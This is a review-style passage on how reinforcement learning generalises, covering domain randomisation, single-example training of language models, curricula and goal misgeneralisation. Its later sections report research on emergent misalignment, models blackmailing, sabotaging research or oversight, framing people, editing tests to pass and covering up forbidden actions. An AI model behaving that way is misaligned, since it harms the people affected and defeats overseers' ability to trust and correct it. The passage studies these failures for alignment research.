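GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, so multiplying every reward by ten leaves its advantages unchanged. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, still found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others. Those tasks did not necessarily improve more, and differences in rewards or advantages did not explain the imbalance. *ASTOR* (2026), a later study of training on several coding tasks, found no consistent benefit from sampling tasks in proportion to the size of their gradients.

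### Overly wide randomisation

Very wide domain randomisation can make a slow, cautious policy the best choice, even if the real robot could safely go faster. Suppose a walking robot falls if it exceeds a speed limit that depends on the floor, and the robot can't observe the limit. Its reward is its speed if it stays upright and -10 if it falls.

If the training floors have limits spread evenly between 1.2 and 1.8 metres per second, the best fixed speed is 1.2. Going faster gains little and risks a heavily penalised fall. If the designer widens the range to 0.2 to 2.8, the best fixed speed drops to 0.2 for the same reason. On a real floor with a limit of 1.5, the robot trained on the wider range walks at a sixth of the speed of the robot trained on the narrower range.

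A policy with memory could avoid this by starting slowly and speeding up on a good floor. Excessive caution may also explain why the walking humanoid described earlier did worse with the widest ranges than with intermediate ones.

### The indoor-training effect

Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Indoor-Training Effect* that agents sometimes play a noisy game better after training in a noise-free version than after training in the noisy game itself. They compare this to learning tennis indoors, without wind, before playing a match outside.

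They built simplified grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. By varying the layout, the noise and the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle, they made 60 variants. To add noise, they changed the probability $p$ of moving from one state to another:

$$p' = \frac{|S|\,p + \delta}{|S| + \sum \delta}$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of states, the sum covers all possible next states, and each $\delta$ is a random number with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. With this noise, a ghost could jump to a square it could not normally reach. If the program sets negative probabilities to zero, about 4% of moves lead somewhere abnormal at the lower noise level and about 17% at the higher one. The researchers drew new noise before each game, so training with noise also exposed an agent to a broader range of conditions.

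The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two algorithms that in their simplest form store a separate value for each action in each state. Each condition had 500 agents, each trained for 1,000 games. On the hardest Pac-Man layout, agents trained without noise earned more reward in the noisy games than those trained with noise. This held at both noise levels, with both algorithms and both ways of exploring. In Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did as well as or better than those trained with it.

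The paper shows the sizes of these advantages only in graphs. It reports p-values below 0.001, but with 500 agents per condition, even a small difference could produce p-values that low. The effect also depended on the setting, and in some Pac-Man games, agents trained with noise did better.

More natural changes to the games gave similar results. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better than agents trained against teleporting ghosts, even when both were tested against teleporting ghosts. The advantage was smaller in a comparison of two kinds of Pong opponent, but the paper's text and figure are inconsistent about which kind was used in training.

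Bono and colleagues attribute the effect to which actions the agents tried in which states. If both agents explore similar situations, the one trained without noise can learn the game more easily. If the noisy game leads to situations that never arise without noise, training with noise has the advantage. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono gives the example of a player who learns only a forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

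Noise could have a lasting effect on an agent's choices. Suppose one action is worth 10 and another 8, but in the noisy game either leads to a loss of 200 on 5% of tries. The first action is still better by 1.9 on average, but the result of a single try has a standard deviation of about 46. With the study's learning rate of 0.05, the agent's estimate of the first action's value would keep fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 7, however long training lasted, so the agent would often prefer the wrong action. Without noise, both estimates would settle and the agent would reliably choose the better action.

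The evidence for the exploration account is mixed. On average, the two agents' exploration differed more in games where training with noise did better, as the account predicts. But the paper also reports positive correlations, of 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong, between the difference in exploration and the advantage of training *without* noise, where the account predicts negative ones. Either the paper has a sign wrong or the two analyses disagree.

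The main experiments used small games and stored values in tables, so what an agent learned about one state did not carry over to similar states. The 2024 version of *The Indoor-Training Effect* reports consistent results for DQNs on Pac-Man, averaged over 50 agents. Bono and colleagues suggest that robots could also benefit, but they did not test this. The result is not a reason to remove variation that the agent must learn to handle, such as the range of conditions that OpenAI's robot hand needed.

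### One mathematics problem

The most extreme case of narrow training comes from language models. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single geometry problem. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, almost the same as the 35.9% it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

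Another problem, about the force of wind on a sail, worked nearly as well. Each training step used 128 copies of it, with eight attempts at each. The answer key listed 12.8, but the correct answer is about 12.7, which the untrained model already gave more than half the time. The table shows average scores on the six tests after training on this problem.

| Starting model | Before training | After one problem | After 1,209 problems |
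|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 |

These scores come from the point in training where each model had its best average on the same tests, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

The benefit also extended beyond mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training on the geometry problem raised the 1.5B model's score from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%.

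Much of the improvement came from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read. The untrained model put its answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% ended in repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any readable answer, right or wrong, the MATH500 score rose to 65.4%, compared with 72.8% when they rewarded correct answers to the sail problem. Learning to finish with a readable answer could therefore account for about four-fifths of the gain.

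The rest may come from the model becoming more likely to use good methods. The model solved the training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for many hundreds more. Adding a bonus for varied answers made this later improvement larger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages the model to try new approaches while the reward keeps its answers correct. Eventually its reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish, though the model still scored 74% on MATH500.

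Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, designed a problem that combines biology, chemistry and physics. The task is to calculate how many photons it takes to break the hydrogen bonds in a piece of DNA. After training on this problem alone, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 30.8% across a range of subjects, compared with 19.5% after training on the full MATH set of several thousand problems and 25.0% after training on a selected part of that set.

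The answer key for this problem also seems to be wrong. Its answer is that two photons are enough, but by the figures in the question, two photons supply about 598.5 kilojoules per mole and the bonds need 600. The untrained model's starting score also suggests that many of its answers were unreadable, since it got 5.1% in biology, where random guessing among ten options would give about 10%.

### When one example is enough

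*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested single-example training on two models and several kinds of task. The tests included SynLogic, which contains 35 types of logic puzzle, and Operation, which involves calculations with newly invented symbols. For the logic tests, the single training example was a SynLogic puzzle.

| Model and test | Before training | After one example | After the full training set |
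|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

The researchers conclude that one example is enough only if the model can already solve many of the test problems when given several tries. The SynLogic comparison is somewhat unfair because Qwen failed the chosen puzzle in all of its initial attempts, so it had little or no reward to learn from. With easier puzzles, both models improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on different types.

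The boundary between strong and weak models is also unclear. Llama counts as weak on MATH500, although it solved 32.5% of the problems before training. Qwen counts as strong on Operation, where it solved 27.2%.

The gains from random rewards, mentioned earlier, also appear to depend on the base model. In experiments that *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that limits on the size of each update strengthen Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that Qwen's training data was contaminated with MATH500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could complete 55% of them, compared with 4% for a Llama model. A third explanation is that stronger models benefit more.

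Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues found no sign of it in Operation, where both models improved. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) instead suggests that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour if the prompt already elicits it from the starting model.

The base model's pretraining data also matters. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning carried skills into a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context, though about 1% of the pretraining data was enough. In *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026), an OLMo model learned its training problems much as Llama and Qwen did, but did not improve on new ones.

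### From easy to hard

A designer can keep a wide range of tasks and still control when the agent trains on each one. The simplest approach is a curriculum that starts with easy tasks and adds harder ones as the agent improves.

Suppose the exit lies behind five locked doors, and an untrained agent gets through each one 10% of the time. If it starts at the first door, it reaches the exit once in 100,000 attempts. If it starts at the last door, it succeeds once in ten. Once it can open that door 90% of the time, the designer moves the start back one door, where it succeeds in 9% of attempts. By the time it starts at the first door again, it has learned the other four and succeeds in about 6.6% of its first attempts, so it has some reward to learn from at every stage.

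In OpenAI's simulated experiments with a robot hand, policies that trained on wide ranges from the start took longer to learn than a policy whose ranges widened gradually. Many language-model projects now adjust difficulty automatically, as RLVE does when it adds harder problems.

### Prioritised level replay

Prioritised level replay chooses which levels to repeat by how much the agent might still learn from them. Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel introduced it in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2021). It works as follows:

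1. The agent plays a level, and the algorithm records the average size of the errors in its value estimates.
2. The algorithm ranks all the levels played so far, with the largest errors first.
3. For the next episode, it picks either a new level or an old one. It chooses an old level with probability proportional to $(1/\text{rank})^{1/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ favours the top ranks more strongly.
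4. It also gives some weight to levels the agent has not played recently, because their recorded errors may be out of date.

With three levels and $\beta = 1$, the probabilities in step 3 are 55%, 27% and 18%. On Procgen, replay raised scores on new levels by more than 76% over a standard algorithm when combined with an existing method that varies the images. Replay alone roughly matched the existing method.

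Prioritising levels by value error also changes the training distribution. *DRED* (2024) found that, in three of the 16 Procgen games, it lowered training scores and did not improve test scores over uniform sampling. In one of the three, Miner, the shift in distribution kept test scores from improving further even when more training levels were available.

### Adversarial environment design

An adversary can also build new levels to suit the agent. If it earned reward whenever the agent failed, it could simply make every maze impossible. PAIRED, which Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this by training a second agent:

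1. The adversary builds a maze.
2. The main agent and the second agent both attempt it.
3. The adversary and the second agent earn the second agent's return minus the main agent's, an estimate of the main agent's *regret*.
4. The main agent learns from its own return, and the cycle repeats.

Regret is the second agent's score minus the main agent's, so a maze where they score 0.8 and 0.3 has a regret of 0.5. Regret is zero on impossible mazes, where both agents fail, and on trivial ones, where both succeed. Agents trained using regret did better on unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random ones.

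Later methods often replaced the adversary by generating levels at random and replaying the most useful ones. In *No Regrets* (2024), Alexander Rutherford, Michael Beukman and colleagues found that the usual estimates of regret correlated with success rate rather than regret, so agents spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. They got better results by choosing levels with high $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on the level. This value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time and about 0.01 for one it solves 99% of the time.

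### Training specialists and merging them

Specialists avoid interference during training because each has its own network. *Policy Distillation* (2015) trained a separate specialist on each of several Atari games, recorded the specialists' play, and then trained one network to match their choices. This combined network did better than a DQN trained on all the games together.

DeepSeek used a similar approach for *DeepSeek-V3.2*. It trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then used them to generate training examples for a single model. That model scored slightly below the specialists, and further reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks closed most of the gap.

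*ASTOR* instead trains one model on several kinds of coding task, because specialist models can get much worse outside their own domain. It adjusts the mixture according to how useful each task currently seems.

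## When abilities transfer, do goals and values transfer too?

In a new setting, an agent can act as capably as before but earn little reward, and appear to pursue a different goal from the one its reward was meant to teach. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation.

### The moved coin

Their main experiment uses CoinRun, the platform game that Cobbe and colleagues used to test how many levels an agent needs. The coin is always at the far right of the level, so running to the end and getting the coin earn exactly the same reward. The experiment went as follows:

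1. The researchers trained agents on many generated levels, each with the coin next to the right-hand wall.
2. They moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach, and tested the agents without further training.
3. They worked out how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible, because an agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes.

The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

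The training levels varied in layout but always had the coin in the same position, so the agent learned to get through new levels but not what to look for in them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably. An agent that ignored the coin would still get about half of these moved coins by accident and so lose only about 1% of the possible return, but that small difference was enough to change what most agents pursued.

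Training doesn't have to cover every position where the goal could appear. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it. Agents in a maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained them to find cheese in the top right corner, then enlarged the area where it could appear. The agents kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

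Agents can also learn a misleading goal that matches the reward only imperfectly. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests, which each used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were worth collecting whenever possible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

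To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through a level:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau|R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau|d)\,\eta(d)$$

The sum on the left covers agents that each pursue some reward function $R$, and the sum on the right covers arbitrary policies $d$, with $\eta$ giving the prior probability of each. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little reward but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, the larger of the two sums. For example, an agent that runs past the coin to the wall behaves as if it were rewarded for moving right, while falling into the first pit fits no sensible goal. Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on the priors, and several goals may fit the same path equally well.

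### Goals learned one after another

Most agents that people use have trained on more than one objective, so an earlier goal may affect what they pursue later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents in small mazes. They used reinforcement learning to train each agent to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in a new maze every episode. They then trained many of the agents to reach a second kind. The objects came in three colours and four shapes, and some mazes also contained an object that brought no reward.

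The researchers trained 298 agents, put each one in mazes with two objects, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that had never been a training goal.

Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but each agent's choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects using three-quarters of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

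Shape usually mattered more than colour, but not always. An agent trained on red crosses preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on red diamonds preferred red objects. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour in their maze test, where an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

Agents often kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger and the preference for the new one stayed weak. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses.

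Brown and Young explain both effects with a simple model of training. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises the values of its two features until they add up to a target. In the simplified version below, all feature values start at zero and change at the same speed, and the target is 2.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
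| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the third row, a red cross is already worth 1 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Training only has to add another 1, which it divides between red and cross. The red diamond ends up worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so the agent would still tend to choose its old goal over its new one. In the second row, the two goals share neither color nor shape, so training on the red cross does not change the values of blue and diamond.

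In the full model, some features can change faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. The fitted strength for crosses was about twice that for red and more than five times that for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls.

Using 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy was 77.3% for a version that used only the last training goal and 87.1% for one that used both goals but not their order, so order mattered little overall. When the researchers removed episodes in which the agent reached neither object and rescaled the rates, the full model's accuracy fell to 79.0%.

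These percentages come from the same agents the researchers used to fit the model. A stricter test measured prediction error, with random guessing scoring 0.368. The model's error was 0.151 on the agents used for fitting and 0.153 on held-out agents. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one goal, it still predicted the choices of agents with two goals with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing and 0.264 for using only the last goal.

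The model therefore predicts new training histories well, at least in this maze. But Brown and Young used one type of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages, and ran each training history only once. Values such as honesty also may not add up as neatly as a colour and a shape.

### Broad misconduct after narrow training

Language models appear to be an exception to the rule that narrow training transfers poorly. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code that the data presented as educational.

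Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and tested for it in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect answers to 6,000 questions. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 questions chosen because they might elicit misconduct. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

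Models trained on each set of incorrect answers misbehaved on unrelated questions, while those trained on correct answers did not. For instance, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misconduct than absurd ones.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for incorrect answers in code, health, law and car maintenance, and misconduct increased in many of these runs. In the supervised experiments, the incorrect answers came from a model that had been told to be wrong, so the trained model might have copied its whole manner. A reward is only a number, so it provides no manner to copy. Later versions of the models became less coherent, so the researchers tested the last version that stayed below a set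 limit on incoherent answers.

Rewarding deliberately bad advice is unlike ordinary training. A more realistic risk is that a model learns to cheat on coding tasks, for example by passing the tests without solving the problem. In that setting, Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misconduct.

To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into many features, of which only a few are active at once. They compared the 2.1 million features before and after supervised training on bad answers, picked 1,000 that had become more active, and tested the effect of strengthening each one. Ten had an especially strong effect on misconduct. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o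 misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better.

This happens because pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of character, and bad answers in one subject make a bad character more likely in every subject. To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose a model writes as a helpful character 99% of the time and a malicious one 1% of the time. The helpful character gives insecure code without warning in 0.1% of its answers, and the malicious one in 50%. By Bayes' rule, one such answer raises the probability of the malicious character from 1% to 83%.

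If a user asks for insecure code to use in a lesson, both characters would provide it, so providing it isn't evidence of malice. This fits the result for educational code. However, fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and the example leaves out a third character who is careless only about code. The explanation works best if such characters are rare in the pretraining data.

On this account, training on insecure code made the model more likely to do things it could already do, much as training on mathematics changes how often a model uses each of its existing strategies. The model would not have learned a new ability, so the finding is compatible with weak transfer of skills.

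*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a rival explanation: narrow fine-tuning erodes the good behaviour that earlier training added. A result from Wang and colleagues counts against the simplest version of this explanation. After supervised training on bad answers, a copy of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal version, although it had no safety training to lose. Under reinforcement learning, however, o3-mini became more misaligned without safety training than with it, so safety training may offer some protection.

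The effect also seems easier to prevent and reverse than the most striking examples suggest. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people instead of synthetic answers, broad misconduct appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Training the insecure-code model on about 200 harmless examples removed the misconduct they had measured, but a good score on their 44 questions can't show that the model behaves well everywhere.

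### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

If training on a few thousand bad answers can change a model's behavior widely, training on a few thousand good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In three fictional situations, the model acted on its own with software tools and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of trials on average.

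The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which it behaved well. They then kept the situations but generated new answers, using added instructions that led the model to reason about its ethics and values. They removed those instructions before training, leaving only the situations and the better answers. In a third dataset, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. All the results in this table come from supervised training.

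| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, even though the advice resembled the tests much less. The model trained on advice also did best in a separate automated audit, where training on test-like situations did not reduce misconduct. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

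Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The result therefore depended heavily on the content of the answers and not only on the advice format, though the rewriting may have improved more than the reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. In one comparison, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They think Claude had been treating the tests as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AI characters often do in fiction. In line with this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

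The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, they added descriptions of software tools and more varied instructions to conversations with harmful requests. The model never needed the tools, but its conduct in the three tests improved faster than when it trained on the plain conversations. The effect was small, and it fits the evidence from games and robots that training should vary the features that will differ later.

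The tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct, and a model may behave better partly because it recognises that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues add that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then gave them all the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values, depending on the documents. This can happen because the same examples of good conduct are compatible with several sets of values, just as the same CoinRun levels were compatible with two goals.

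Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). This is consistent with the results on advice, which were notable because the more obvious training had failed to carry over, but it suggests that such successes are still not routine.

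There is also evidence that fixes for specific faults can generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used to design them, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each fault already had a public test to aim at, and there may be no such test for a general flaw in a model's character.

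### Is ability an easier target than good values?

Some alignment researchers expect the gap between ability and values to persist as models improve. One reason is that almost any demanding task rewards general ability. If a developer makes a game harder than intended, the model will still learn something useful from it. Training promotes good values only if they increase the reward, and a small mistake in how the reward is set can promote something else. For example, if the people who rate answers prefer agreeable ones, training will encourage flattery.

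An agent can also correct its errors of ability from experience more readily than its errors of value. If a coding agent wrongly believes that a function sorts a list, its program fails, and it can find the mistake without a trainer's help. But if it has learned to make tests pass whether or not the program works, it can edit the tests and succeed by its own standard. CoinRun shows the same asymmetry on a small scale. The agent learned to jump over obstacles from every level, but it could learn to look for the coin only from levels where the coin had been moved.

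This argument is right about feedback, but it overstates how easily abilities usually transfer. Agents trained on Breakout failed when the background changed, and language models trained in one text environment gained only about three points in others. The abilities that transfer most widely in language models come from pretraining on a vast range of text. That text also contains a lot about what people value, so alignment training may only need to bring out a good character that the model can already represent.

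The success of small amounts of advice and the recovery after 200 harmless examples both support this reply. The insecure-code experiments weaken it by showing that a bad character can be just as easy to bring out. If further training can change a model's conduct so easily for better or worse, good conduct now is limited evidence of good conduct after the next stage of training.

Another reply is that a model whose goal is to do what its developers intend would treat its own bad tendencies as mistakes, and greater ability would help it correct them. But it is hard to give a model that goal in the first place, because a model whose goal is to win people's approval may give nearly the same answers during training.

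Optimists can also point to how well existing models behave. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current language models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained worried about future ones. But by December 2026, Lindsey had listed cases in which Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

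Good behaviour is less reassuring the further a model's future uses are from its training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares most current tests to showing an image classifier a new fork of a familiar design. Giving a model trained as a chatbot far greater power would be more like showing the classifier a two-tined wooden fork from below, in strange light.
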